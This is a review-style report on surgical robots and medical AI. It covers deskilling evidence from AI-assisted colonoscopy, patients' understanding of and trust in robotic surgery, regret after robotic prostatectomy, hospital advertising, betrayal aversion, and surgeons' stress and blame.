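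A better-designed study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 per cent while using it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After the researchers adjusted for some doctors finding more polyps than others, the group's final rate hardly differed from its starting rate.

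The Norwegian results don't simply overturn the Polish ones, because Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after it had been withdrawn. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, which fits Osmani's idea of a change in habits. But their study was limited because the doctors judged polyp size by eye and some of the less experienced ones did few examinations in the final phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio of finding a polyp after AI versus before runs from 0.76 to 1.12, so a modest loss remains possible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, counts only the Polish study as direct evidence of deskilling.

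A more hopeful three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors also learn from ordinary practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

Neither the worrying nor the reassuring results transfer easily to surgical robots. The colonoscopy doctors still handled the instrument and looked at the bowel in every examination, while the AI pointed things out. A surgeon who supervises a robot also gives up the handwork, so she could lose more skill than they did. Trainees might never acquire the skill, since they can complete an operation by following prompts without learning how its steps fit together. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes testing for this by removing the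 guidance and seeing whether the trainee can still perform.

### When assistance makes surgeons better

Automated help can still benefit surgeons. Many of the 32 studies of robotic assistants that Colan and colleagues reviewed found that people worked faster or with less effort. In one, an assistant that handled the needle cut total stitching time by 20 per cent. In another, a robot that detected and sucked away blood significantly reduced the surgeon's workload. For ten participants, a camera that adapted to the stage of the task cut the time taken by about a quarter. In *Task segmentation based on transition state clustering for surgical robot assistance* (2024), a robot adjusted the position of a tool for four people with no surgical training. All four finished faster, by between 11 and 25 per cent, and their mental workload fell by about 27 per cent.

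Lower workload could also improve supervision, because a surgeon who doesn't have to steer the camera can pay more attention to the tissue. But she may not do so, as the disengaged bedside teams show. These experiments involved no live patients and mainly measured how well people did while the assistant was working. The flight simulator aid also improved performance on the events where it worked.

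A surgeon who misses some of the machine's errors may still benefit from its help, depending on how well she would do alone. In the earlier example, 5 per cent of guides are wrong and surgeons accept guides at the rates that Morais and colleagues found. If a surgeon uses her own judgement whenever she rejects a guide, the guides reduce her errors only if that judgement is wrong more than about 4 per cent of the time. A trainee might well benefit from such a system, but an expert who errs in 1 per cent of cases would make more errors with it than without it.

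## How far do patients and the public trust surgical robots, and do they know what the robots do?

Many patients don't know whether the surgeon or the robot does the operating, so the trust they report may rest on a wrong idea of what the robot does. People more readily accept robots that a surgeon controls than robots that act by themselves. Patients who already have a surgeon generally care more about the surgeon's advice than about the robot. Much of this evidence comes from small surveys of people who chose to respond.

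### Who patients think is operating

Al Dihan, Alghamdi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge, Attitude, Awareness, and Future Expectations of Robotic Surgery in Patients*, surveyed 304 patients and relatives in the waiting rooms of surgical clinics in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. Only 29 per cent had heard of robotic surgery. Asked how it works, they gave answers that fit very different machines:

| Answer | Share | Robot that the answer fits |
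|---|---|---|
| The surgeon controls the robot's arms and instruments | 34.5% | The da Vinci |
| The robot operates while a trained surgeon stands by | 33.6% | A bone mill such as the TSolution One |
| The surgeon tells the robot what to do and it follows each command | 14.1% | Arguably the da Vinci |
| The surgeon is not in the room and the robot follows its software | 9.2% | None in ordinary clinical use |
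| Unsure or no answer | 8.6% | |

The clinics treated urology, gynaecology, bowel and chest patients, and in these specialties the surgeon usually controls the robot. The third who thought that the surgeon merely stands by were therefore probably wrong about any robot they were likely to encounter, although they would have been right about some hip and knee replacements. Al Dihan and colleagues report that 56.9 per cent had a mistaken belief about the robot's autonomy. That figure includes people who said that the robot follows each command, which is close to the standard definition of a Level 0 robot. Without those people, the share is about 43 per cent.

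*From expectations to experiences* (Jauniaux, Anand and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies with 4,033 participants and found that between 10 and 30 per cent believed the robot was completely autonomous. In the United Arab Emirates, *Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Elhadi, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2026) found that 85 per cent of 508 adults had heard of robotic surgery, but only 38 per cent knew that a surgeon sits at a control unit and operates the arms. Medical students may be no better informed. In *Medical students’ perceptions and curriculum preferences for robotic surgery in Oman*, only 29.1 per cent of the students said that the surgeon operates the robotic arms, although this was the most common answer.

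Some patients are unsure about robotic surgery even after having it. Watkins, Skaggs and Mikhail (2026), in *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, surveyed 116 spine patients at a Los Angeles hospital between May 2025 and March 2026. Overall, 69 per cent thought that a robot could perform most or all of the surgery, as did eight of the 15 patients who had already had a robotic operation. Three of those 15 didn't know whether the surgeon had used a robot on them. Robots for spinal surgery mainly help the surgeon to plan and line up the screws, but the survey asked how much a robot "can" perform, so some patients may have been thinking of future robots.

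### Too much trust or too little?

Some surveys ask people to compare robotic surgery with the alternatives. Checking their answers against trial results can show whether patients trust robots too much, which trust scores alone can't show.

Survey respondents have both underestimated and overestimated surgical robots. In a survey by Muaddi and colleagues, which Jauniaux and colleagues describe, 72.1 per cent of participants thought surgical errors were more likely in robotic than in ordinary keyhole surgery. Trials have mostly found similar complication rates, so this looks like undertrust. In an American survey by Pagani and colleagues, two-thirds of respondents believed that robotic surgery gave better results. Farrell, Hennessy and colleagues cite that survey in *Patient Perceptions of Robotic-Assisted Hip and Knee Arthroplasty Among Orthopaedic Outpatient Attendees* (2026) and point out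 that good trials of robotic knee replacement have shown no advantage after ten years in how well the knee works or how long the implant lasts.

Some favourable beliefs about surgical robots are well founded. Watkins and colleagues found that 65 per cent of the patients they surveyed expected a robot to make spinal surgery more accurate, and the evidence for spine robots is strongest on screw placement. But 46 per cent also expected a shorter recovery, on which studies differ. People seem to assume that a more precise machine will produce a better outcome, which it doesn't always do.

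### What people say they would accept

The largest survey is a Eurobarometer poll from March 2017, in which interviewers telephoned 27,901 people in the 28 countries then in the European Union and asked how they would feel about a robot performing a medical operation on them. Unlike most research on this subject, the poll used samples designed to represent each country. Its main weakness is that the question doesn't mention a surgeon, and so describes a robot operating without one, which hardly any patient would have encountered.

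*Do People Trust in Robot-Assisted Surgery?* (Torrent-Sellens, Jiménez-Zarco and Saigí-Rubió, 2021) found, surprisingly, that people with a better attitude towards robots, and people who had heard more about them, seemed to trust them less in surgery. More likely, the questionnaire numbered its answers from the most positive down, as many do, in which case the negative coefficients mean the opposite. The paper also found that people who had used robots at home or at work trusted them more. This finding is more reliable because the researchers built the experience scale themselves, from 0 for none to 2 for a lot.

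Small changes in the question can change the result a great deal. A 2012 Eurobarometer poll found only four member states where more than a third of people would be comfortable with a robot operating on them, according to MaltaToday's *One in three not interested in technology*. Yet Porsche's *Most patients would allow robots to operate on them* (2017), a press release about a survey by the carmaker's consulting firm, reports that three in four Germans had no objection. Of all those surveyed, 41 per cent agreed only if the robot was less risky than a doctor. About a third agreed without this condition, which is much closer to the European figures. The 41 per cent gave the most sensible answer on offer, since they tied their trust to the robot's safety.

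Only 18 per cent of 1,021 adults polled for the Royal College of Radiologists said they would support AI performing surgery independently, according to a British news report, *Most Brits do not want AI to replace doctors, poll finds*.

Shen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, defined three kinds of robot for 1,221 Americans and asked about each: a robot that the surgeon controls, a "semiautonomous" robot that guides the surgeon but doesn't act without her, and an autonomous robot that performs tasks on its own. People were more positive about the first two than about the autonomous robot. No definition covered a robot that carries out a step while a surgeon supervises, the kind engineers are now testing on animals.

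The data are also older than they look, since Shen and colleagues collected them in October 2020. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and paid each participant 25 cents. They concluded that views about safety, reliability and efficiency drive people's attitudes, but their questions measured safety and reliability poorly. Questions about the same belief should get similar answers, and a statistic called Cronbach's alpha measures how far they do. The questions on physical risk scored 0.22 and those on reliability 0.26. Shen and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as low, so it isn't clear what these questions measured.

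Elhadi and colleagues ran their survey in the Emirates between July and November 2025. Half of the participants preferred a traditional surgeon, a third preferred one assisted by a robot, and the rest had no preference. When the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income, understanding and other factors, only perceived safety predicted the choice. Compared with people who were unsure about safety, those who thought robotic surgery safe had three times the odds of preferring it, and those who thought it unsafe had about a twelfth of the odds. This is weaker evidence than the odds suggest, because calling a robot safe and preferring it may express the same attitude.

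People who knew that the surgeon operates the arms were about as likely to prefer the robot as those who didn't (35 against 32 per cent). They were less likely to insist on a traditional surgeon (42 against 55 per cent) and more likely to have no preference (24 against 13 per cent). Knowledge may have made people more neutral about robots, but the survey can't establish that it did. Its participants were also unusual, since 79 per cent had a degree and nearly a third worked in health care.

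A Vanderbilt University team interviewed 50 surgical patients at length about supervised robots between April and July 2025. *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* reports that 56 per cent were quite or extremely willing to have an operation with such a robot. More than four in ten were highly willing if the robot controlled the instruments, but only 14 per cent were if it made decisions that could leave them disabled.

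With 50 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 56 per cent figure runs from about 42 to 69 per cent. The figure therefore doesn't establish that most patients would agree. The team contacted 572 patients, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviewers also began by presenting several benefits of the technology. The interviews are better evidence of the reasons patients give than of how many patients hold each view.

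### Does a demonstration inform people or persuade them?

Trust can rise quickly when people see a robot at work. In autumn 2024 a hospital in Lugano, Switzerland, held an open day at which visitors watched a spine robot work on a mannequin, tried it on a model and talked to surgeons and the manufacturer's representatives. Fumagalli, Moniakis and colleagues surveyed 109 visitors for *Public Perception of Robot-Assisted Spine Surgery* (2025). The share who felt reassured by having a robot in surgery rose from 61.3 per cent before the demonstration to 81.9 per cent afterwards, and the share who would prefer a hospital with such a robot rose from 50.5 to 64.5 per cent.

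The visitors learned almost nothing about how often the robot fails. Suppose a visitor thinks it equally likely that the robot fails in 5 per cent of operations or in 0.1 per cent. A single demonstration would probably succeed at either rate, so watching one success should raise her confidence in the lower rate only from 50 to about 51 per cent. A success on a mannequin should raise it even less, because a mannequin doesn't breathe or bleed.

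A demonstration can also calibrate trust by showing people that a surgeon controls the robot. A visitor who feared that the robot would operate alone has good reason to be reassured by this. But before the demonstration, about four in five visitors already believed that the robot couldn't make its own decisions, and 84.3 per cent believed that it couldn't operate without a surgeon in the room. Correcting the others' mistaken beliefs could account for the whole rise only if nearly all of them had been uneasy before and felt reassured afterwards. The questionnaire didn't repeat these questions after the demonstration, so nobody can check whether this happened.

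Persuasion therefore probably explains much of the rise. The study had no comparison group, and visitors may have wanted to please the surgeons who had just shown them the machine. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that the visitors were probably already interested in the hospital. They also warn that promoting the robot may draw attention away from computer navigation without a robot, which is reported to be about as accurate.

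Jauniaux and colleagues describe an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which phrases such as "state of the art" made people more likely to choose robotic surgery, whatever the clinical evidence. Such phrases contain no information about reliability, so any trust they add is unearned. In another study in the same review, 75 per cent of patients who watched an information video chose the robot, compared with 31.3 per cent of those who had ordinary counselling. The video may have corrected real misunderstandings, but higher acceptance alone doesn't show that it did. *Robotic surgery* (2024) reports that facts given during a survey made people more comfortable. This finding has the same limitation, because not all facts about surgical robots should reassure people.

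### Why people may trust a machine too little

Psychologists have proposed two main explanations for why people reject machines that do better than humans. One is that people forgive a human's mistakes more easily. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were especially likely to avoid it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

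This may apply to surgeons, who see their robots fail, but it fits patients poorly. Only 3.9 per cent of the people surveyed in Riyadh believed that a surgical robot had ever malfunctioned during an operation, and 84 per cent were unsure. Yet 51 per cent named internal damage from a malfunction as their concern, a fear that can't come from watching robots make mistakes. It may come from films, from experience with other machines, or from the thought of being unconscious while something goes wrong. The patients at Vanderbilt reasoned from everyday technology, which they had seen "glitch".

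Losing trust after one failure can also be rational. If a manufacturer says its robot fails once in 1,000 operations and a surgeon sees it fail in the first one she watches, she has good reason to doubt the figure. The people in the forecasting experiments made a clearer mistake, because they had seen the algorithm do better.

Later work suggests that aversion to algorithms varies and can change. In six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This is compatible with the earlier finding of aversion if people start out trusting algorithms and turn against them after seeing errors. But errors don't always have that effect, because volunteers in the Georgia Tech fire experiment followed a robot they had just watched fail. They were in an apparent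 emergency, whereas people choosing a forecaster have time to think.

Control also matters. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A patient under anaesthetic can't correct the robot, but she may feel that the surgeon does so for her. Nearly all the patients at Vanderbilt wanted the surgeon to keep a high level of control over every part of the operation. That control should reassure patients only as far as the surgeon can correct the robot, and the evidence on supervision gives them some reason to be less reassured than they are.

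The other explanation is that people think a machine will treat them as an average case. Chiara Longoni and colleagues called this "uniqueness neglect" in 2019. In one of their experiments, students were less willing to sign up for a stress assessment by a computer than by a doctor, although the researchers described both as equally accurate. The reluctance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more different from others, and it faded when the researchers described the machine's care as tailored to the individual.

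The worry has some basis in surgery, because a robot trained on ordinary anatomy may well fail on an unusual patient, but not every patient shares it. One man at Vanderbilt expected a robot to tailor his operation better than a surgeon could, by comparing his age, weight and other conditions with those of thousands of earlier patients. About a third of those interviewed were willing to give the robot a high level of control over taking patients' preferences into account. They may have trusted it too much, because nobody has shown that a surgical robot can do this.

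### Trust borrowed from the surgeon

Surveys of patients choosing a surgeon give a different impression from surveys of the public, and suggest that few patients seek out a robot. When Watkins and colleagues asked their spine patients to choose between the same operation with and without a robot, both offered by surgeons they trusted, 73 per cent had no preference. Only six of the 94 who gave a yes-or-no answer had looked for a surgeon who used robots. *Patient Perspective on Robotic-Assisted Total Joint Arthroplasty* surveyed 498 American joint-replacement patients. Of these, 97.7 per cent had not sought out their surgeon for robotic skills, and 69.1 per cent were interested in the robot but unsure of its benefits. Farrell and colleagues surveyed 117 patients at an Irish clinic, and 85.5 per cent would not change surgeon to get a robot.

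Patients without a firm view of the robot often adopt the surgeon's. Jauniaux and colleagues found several studies in which patients had no preference or mainly followed the recommendation of the surgeon or another clinician. Patients at Vanderbilt said much the same about robots that act partly on their own. *Robots for surgeons?* (Szabó, Őrsi and Csukonyi, 2024), an online survey of 197 people in Hungary, found that the more people believed the surgeon could operate the robot competently, the more willing they were to have robotic surgery (a correlation of 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match). Willingness correlated even more strongly with belief in the robot's own reliability (0.78), so trust in the surgeon is not the only thing that matters. The sample was young and mostly female, and included many students.

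The robot can also make people trust the surgeon or the hospital more. In Riyadh, 62 per cent of respondents thought that hospitals with robots were better, although only 21 per cent wanted robotic surgery for themselves. Nearly half of the people in Pagani and colleagues' survey would rather have a surgeon who did few operations but used a robot than one who did many without it. That is probably a bad choice. In *What's fueling the debate over robotic knee surgery?*, published by Becker's ASC, a surgeon named Pincus says that the number of operations a surgeon performs is the only thing shown to drive results in joint replacement. The ROLARR trial of rectal surgery also found no sign that the robot reduced conversions to open surgery for surgeons who had done only 30 robotic operations.

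A patient can reasonably rely on a surgeon's recommendation when the surgeon knows things the patient can't easily find out. The surgeon should have done the operation many times with this robot, know how her own patients fared, and be able to offer another method if it would suit the patient better. Her recommendation is less reliable if she is still learning, can offer only the robot, or works for a hospital that needs to pay for the robot. Patients can ask about most of this before consenting.

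Even a skilled and honest surgeon can learn only so much from her own operations. If she has done 100 without a serious robot failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. She has to rely on trials and registries to learn about rarer failures and about late effects such as cancer recurrences. The surgeon controls a da Vinci's movements, so most of what happens depends on her, and a patient who trusts her has reason to trust most of the operation. If a robot chooses its own movements, her years of good results by hand are no evidence that it will choose well, or that she will stop it in time when it doesn't.

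## What does misplaced trust cost patients and surgeons psychologically?

A patient who trusts a surgical robot too much may be disappointed by a result that her surgeon considers normal, and may later regret her choice or feel betrayed. A surgeon who trusts it too much may feel guilty about an error she failed to catch. Too little trust can make a patient anxious or lead her to refuse a better operation, and it can exhaust a surgeon who checks every movement. The evidence from robotic surgery is mostly about disappointment and regret, and it's unclear whether inflated expectations of the robot cause them. The evidence on betrayal and guilt comes mainly from laboratory experiments and other kinds of medicine.

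### Regret after prostate surgery

Removing a cancerous prostate can leave a man leaking urine or unable to have erections, so he may regret the operation even if it cures him. *Satisfaction and regret after open retropubic or robot-assisted laparoscopic radical prostatectomy* (Schroeck and colleagues, 2008) surveyed men who had the operation at a single centre between 2000 and 2007, by either robotic or open surgery. Of the 400 who replied, 19 per cent regretted their choice of treatment. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of regret were three times as high after robotic surgery as after open surgery (confidence interval 1.5 to 6.1). For example, if one man in ten regretted open surgery, about one in four would regret robotic surgery.

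The researchers thought the men who had robotic surgery had more regrets "possibly because of higher expectation of an 'innovative' procedure". Their analysis allowed for urinary and other symptoms, so worse side effects don't easily explain the difference. But a questionnaire sent out after surgery is a poor way to measure what men expected beforehand.

Schroeck, Krupski and colleagues therefore questioned another 171 men before surgery, in *Pretreatment expectations of patients undergoing robotic assisted laparoscopic or open retropubic radical prostatectomy* (2012). Men who had chosen the robot expected to leave hospital, return to physical activity and regain erections sooner than men having open surgery, but they did not expect to regain bladder control any sooner. Good evidence supported only the shorter hospital stay. The study supports the first half of the explanation, that robotic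 patients expected too much, but it did not measure whether these men came to regret their choice.

Three later studies, all done at least partly in Germany, did not find more regret after robotic surgery. Baunacke, Schmidt and colleagues found similar regret after both operations, according to ecancer's *Most men do not regret their choices for prostate cancer surgery*. Wolff, Burchardt and colleagues (2022), in *Patients Regret Their Choice of Therapy Significantly Less Frequently after Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy*, found less regret after robotic surgery. Hirtsiefer, Kümmel and colleagues (2026), in *Function drives 1‐year decision regret in radical prostatectomy*, also found less at first, but the difference disappeared when they compared similar patients. All three studies used the Decision Regret Scale, which scores answers to five questions from 0 (no regret) to 100.

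| Study | Years of surgery | Men | Regret | After adjustment or matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeck, 2008 | 2000–2007 | 400 | 19% overall | Three times the odds after robotic surgery |
| Baunacke and colleagues | 2008–2013 | 936 | Score of 12 after robotic surgery, 15 after open | No clear difference |
| Wolff and colleagues | 2018–2020 | 642 | Score above 15 in 28.1% after robotic surgery, 46.2% after open | About half the odds after robotic surgery |
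| Hirtsiefer and colleagues | From 2022 | 419 | Average of 7.4 after robotic surgery, 11.3 after open | No clear difference |

Wolff and colleagues suggest that in the robot's early years, patients expected too much of it and surgeons were still learning to use it. Both problems could have faded by 2018. Wolff and colleagues' own result may partly reflect that the men who had robotic surgery were younger and had less advanced cancer. They adjusted for these differences, but Hirtsiefer and colleagues went further by matching men of similar age, income and cancer risk within hospitals that offered both operations. In the matched groups, the average scores were almost equal, at 6.9 after robotic surgery and 7.4 after open surgery.

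The men in the 2026 study also provide the best available test of whether high expectations lead to regret, because the same team had questioned them before surgery. *Information Behaviour and Knowledge of Patients Before Radical Prostatectomy* (Hirtsiefer, Vogelgesang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 55 per cent of the robotic patients who compared the two operations thought the robot was better at curing the cancer, against 5 per cent of the open-surgery patients. Most studies find no difference between the operations in curing cancer. The evidence on erections is more mixed, and 79 per cent of robotic patients and 17 per cent of open-surgery patients expected the robot to do better. If such beliefs led to regret, the robotic patients should have had more regret than the open-surgery patients a year later, but they did not.

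This counts against the 2008 explanation but doesn't refute it. Neither paper reports whether the men who overrated the robot were the ones who later had regrets, and a comparison of group averages could hide such a link. Believing that the robot is better than open surgery might also protect a man from regret, because he can tell himself that a poor result would have been worse with open surgery.

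A man who had open surgery may regret not having had robotic surgery if he wrongly believes it would have preserved his erections. Overtrust in robots could therefore distress patients who were never treated with one. Hirtsiefer and colleagues recommend telling open-surgery patients in particular that they are at no measurable disadvantage.

Men's expectations of the operation may matter more than their expectations of the robot. A year after surgery, 54 per cent said their erections were worse than they had expected, 23 per cent said the same of their bladder control, and 10 per cent said the same of the cancer treatment. Men with poor sexual function had roughly three times the odds of high regret, whichever operation they had. Some men may have remembered their expectations as higher than they were, because they answered after being disappointed. In the review by Jauniaux and colleagues,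 dissatisfied patients also generally complained of unmet expectations or unexpected complications and did not explicitly blame the robot.

In the study by Wolff and colleagues, men who chose the type of surgery together with their doctor had about 40 per cent lower odds of high regret than men whose doctor chose alone. However, the men were asked about their role in the decision after the operation, and those unhappy with the result may remember having less say than they had.

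### Advertising and disappointment

The clearest evidence that inflated expectations cause disappointment comes from heart surgery. An American hospital advertised robotic bypass operations to the public for a year. *Direct to consumer advertising of robotic heart bypass surgery* (Kiani, Kurian and colleagues, 2016) compared 54 patients who had the operation after responding to the advertisements with 77 whom doctors had referred. The two groups did equally well in the first 30 days and were equally satisfied after three weeks. In interviews at six months and four years, the patients who had responded to the advertisements more often said that the size of the cuts and the recovery time had not met their expectations.

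Both groups had similar clinical results, so a worse operation is unlikely to explain the disappointment. But the patients who responded to the advertisements were younger, and people who seek out a new operation may be harder to please. They were also disappointed only about particular points, and the surgeon's expertise had met their expectations.

Much of the hospital advertising that researchers have examined gave patients little reason to lower their hopes. Schiavone, Kuo and colleagues (2012), in *The commercialization of robotic surgery*, checked the websites of 432 American hospitals and found that 192 promoted robotic gynaecological surgery. Of these, 64 per cent used the manufacturer's stock images and 24 per cent used its text, while fewer than 2 per cent discussed complications. Harvard Health's *Hospitals mislead patients about robotic surgery* describes a similar check of 400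 hospital websites, which found that nearly all the sites that described robotic surgery claimed it was clinically superior. Both surveys are more than a decade old, and hospitals may have become more careful since.

Advertisements also affect what patients choose. A press release by Stone, *Will You Let a Robot Assist in Surgery on You*, describes a study by Tae Jung Yoon and Tongil Kim of about 140,000 patient records from Florida between 2011 and 2015. Each extra dollar per 100 residents that hospitals spent on television advertisements for robotic surgery in a quarter made patients 13.9 per cent more likely to have it. American rules require drug advertisements to give a balanced view of risks and benefits, but not television advertisements for operations or devices. Patients who responded to the advertisements were not necessarily worse off. Those who had robotic surgery left hospital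 about five hours sooner, and Yoon and Kim think the advertising can benefit people whose insurance covers most of the cost.

The way robotic surgery is described can change whether people choose it. In *The impact of marketing language on patient preference for robot-assisted surgery* (2015), Dixon and colleagues asked 38 people at a surgical clinic to choose twice between robotic and ordinary keyhole surgery for an imagined bowel cancer. Twelve chose the robot when the description called it "innovative" and "state-of-the-art" but not when it explained that the evidence was uncertain. Because the descriptions differed in both praise and warning, the experiment can't show how many of the twelve were attracted by the praise and how many were put off by the warning.

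### Harm from something meant to protect

Some people react more strongly to harm when it comes from something they trusted to keep them safe. Psychologists and economists call this betrayal aversion, and the evidence for it comes from laboratory experiments, not surgery. In 2003, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars with different airbags, an experiment described in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015). With the first airbag, a driver in a serious accident had a 2 per cent chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1 per cent, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the force of the airbag would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived.

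Among 10,000 drivers in serious accidents, about 200 would die with the first airbag and 101 with the second, including one killed by the airbag itself. Koehler and Gershoff found that people tend to pick the first, accepting 99 more deaths to eliminate a very small risk of betrayal.

People may not react this way to a surgical robot, because an airbag's only purpose is to protect, whereas a da Vinci is a tool for carrying out a treatment. Bone-cutting arms that enforce a boundary, like the Mako, are more like airbags. A patient might find a nerve injury from such a machine especially hard to accept if her hospital had recommended it for its safe boundaries, even if such injuries were rarer with the machine than without it.

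Aimone and colleagues explain that researchers also disagree about whether betrayal requires intent. If it does, a robot can't betray anyone. Koehler and Gershoff found that people judge deliberate betrayal more severely if the betrayer had a duty to protect. Treason, for example, seems worse in a military officer than in an orchestra conductor. Surgeons and hospitals have such a duty, so a patient injured by a robot may feel betrayed by whoever recommended it.

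Other experiments suggest that people might tolerate a robot's failures better than a surgeon's. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) found that people in six countries were less willing to take a risk when the outcome depended on another person than when it depended on chance, even though the payoffs and probabilities were the same. Patients who regard a robot's breakdown as bad luck may therefore accept it more readily than a surgeon's lapse, but the airbag experiment suggests the opposite for patients who regard the robot as a protector. People also varied widely in a similar game, in which Aimone and colleagues found that 45 per cent of 56 students demanded better odds to rely on a person than on chance, while 32 per cent demanded better odds to rely on chance.

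Researchers could test this directly by describing two operations to patients, one by hand that seriously injures 2 patients in 100 and one by robot that seriously injures 1 in 100 plus an additional 1 in 10,000. They would tell some patients that the robot causes the additional 1 in 10,000 injuries and others that the surgeon or the disease does. If more patients rejected the robotic operation when the robot was the cause, despite the same injury rates, that would be betrayal aversion.

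Koehler and Gershoff (2011) later found, in *Safety First*, that people showed less betrayal aversion when the product did harm by failing to act, when they saw pictures of the risks, and when they chose for somebody else. Patients might therefore mind a robot that cuts an artery more than one that fails to seal it. A surgeon choosing for a patient might also accept a robot that the patient would refuse given the same figures.

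Scholars disagree about whether such a refusal is a mistake. *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2005), a reply to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, defends people who avoid the risk of betrayal. If betrayal makes an injury worse to live with, a patient has some reason to accept extra risk to avoid being betrayed. This defence is stronger for surgical injuries than for deaths caused by airbags, because the injured patient survives to feel betrayed. But it can justify only a limited amount of extra risk, and doubling the risk of serious injury seems far too much.

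### Fear of the robot

There is little evidence that patients are more anxious before robotic operations than before other surgery. Ergani, Ozbilen and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of the type of surgery performed due to prostate cancer*, measured anxiety in 149 men in Turkey the day before prostate surgery, after telling them which method the surgeon would use. On a scale from 20 to 80, where 42 or more counts as serious anxiety, the average was 44.8 before robotic surgery and 45.9 before open surgery. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

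However, the patients who had robotic surgery had less aggressive cancers and so perhaps less to worry about, which could have hidden some added fear of the robot. The study also excluded men with a history of anxiety and did not ask the others how much they trusted the robot. The robot may have made some men calmer and others more frightened, leaving the average unchanged.

Ergani and colleagues conclude that explaining the operation reduces anxiety, because the men scored lower on how they felt at that moment than on how they felt in general. But those scores measure different things, and the study had no comparison group that went without an explanation. About a quarter of the men scored higher after the explanation. *Application of 3D printing surgical training models in the preoperative assessment* reports that letting patients handle a 3D-printed model of their kidney before robotic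 surgery can relieve negative feelings. The model shows patients their tumour and blood vessels, so any relief may have little to do with trust in the robot.

Zhu, Bian and colleagues (2025) measured trust and anxiety together in a Chinese study, *An empirical study on the psychological impact of medical AI on patients*. They randomly assigned 160 dental patients to treatment led by a supervised robot or to treatment by hand, and report less anxiety with the robot, especially when a screen displayed its progress. The results are hard to rely on. The paper gives identical averages and spreads for anxiety in its first two experiments, one with students and one with patients. In the third, the researchers describe measuring anxiety before the operation, when the patients could not yet have seen the screen. They also didn't examine whether the patients' trust was justified.

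In the survey *Robotic-assisted surgery in Egypt*, patients who had any fears about robotic surgery had about one-twelfth the odds of preferring it compared with patients who had none. These were stated preferences, and many frightened patients might still agree to robotic surgery if their surgeon recommended it.

Refusing robotic surgery can harm patients when the robot is better. If surgeons reproduced the results of the REAL trial of rectal cancer surgery, about one in 42 patients who refused the robot would have a recurrence that it could have prevented. That patient would probably never connect the recurrence with her refusal, since cancers also return after robotic surgery. Undertrust may therefore cause less regret than overtrust even when it does more physical harm. But refusal isn't always undertrust, since good evidence supports choosing open surgery for early cervical cancer.

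### Strain, guilt and blame among surgeons

Some surgical staff feel anxious when working with an unfamiliar robot. *Physical and mental stress assessment during robotic-arm assisted total knee arthroplasty* reports on three surgeons and their teams during knee replacements. In 80 per cent of cases, staff reported no anxiety beforehand. Surgeons reported severe anxiety in 10 per cent and technicians in 15 per cent, and the researchers suggest that the new technology may have contributed. Heart rates also changed significantly during several steps of the operation. A team that has rarely used a robot has good reason to be wary, so anxiety about it is not necessarily undertrust.

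Constant checking is a strain, but a surgeon is right to watch every movement of a robot that has been used in only eight operations. The strain is a result of undertrust only if the robot is known to be reliable and she still can't bring herself to check it less. At the console of a da Vinci, isolation from the rest of the team can add to the strain.

Surgeons can also suffer when they harm a patient. Doctors in many fields describe guilt and loss of confidence after an error, and in 2000 the physician Albert Wu called them the "second victims" of medical mistakes. A robot may complicate these feelings. In the chest operation that Alemzadeh and colleagues describe, a failed component, poor training and the surgeon's own decision all played a part. After a case like that, a surgeon could reasonably blame the machine, the hospital or herself, at least partly.

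Hindsight could make a supervising surgeon's guilt worse. If a robot injured someone by following one of the wrong cutting guides from the experiment by Morais and colleagues, the error would look obvious afterwards, and the surgeon might not realise that most of her colleagues would have missed it too. Some surgeons, however, may find it easy to blame the robot. They would feel less guilt, but they might also fail to learn from a mistake that was partly their own.

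Other people may blame the surgeon as well. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator is blamed for the failure of an automated system that the operator could only partly control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

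Elish's idea fits a surgeon who has half a second to stop an instrument moving towards an artery. It fits a da Vinci less well, because the surgeon directs the movements herself. A critic could also say that a supervising surgeon deserves some of the blame, since she chose to use the robot and accepted the duty to watch it. How much blame is fair depends on whether she had a realistic chance to intervene. Elish's argument concerns who gets blamed and does not measure how much distress the blame causes.

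### How to measure misplaced trust and distress together

None of these studies measures both how far each person's trust departs from the robot's reliability and how much distress follows. Hirtsiefer and colleagues came closest by recording men's beliefs before surgery and their regret a year later. A study linking misplaced trust to distress would need to separate trust in the robot from trust in the operation.

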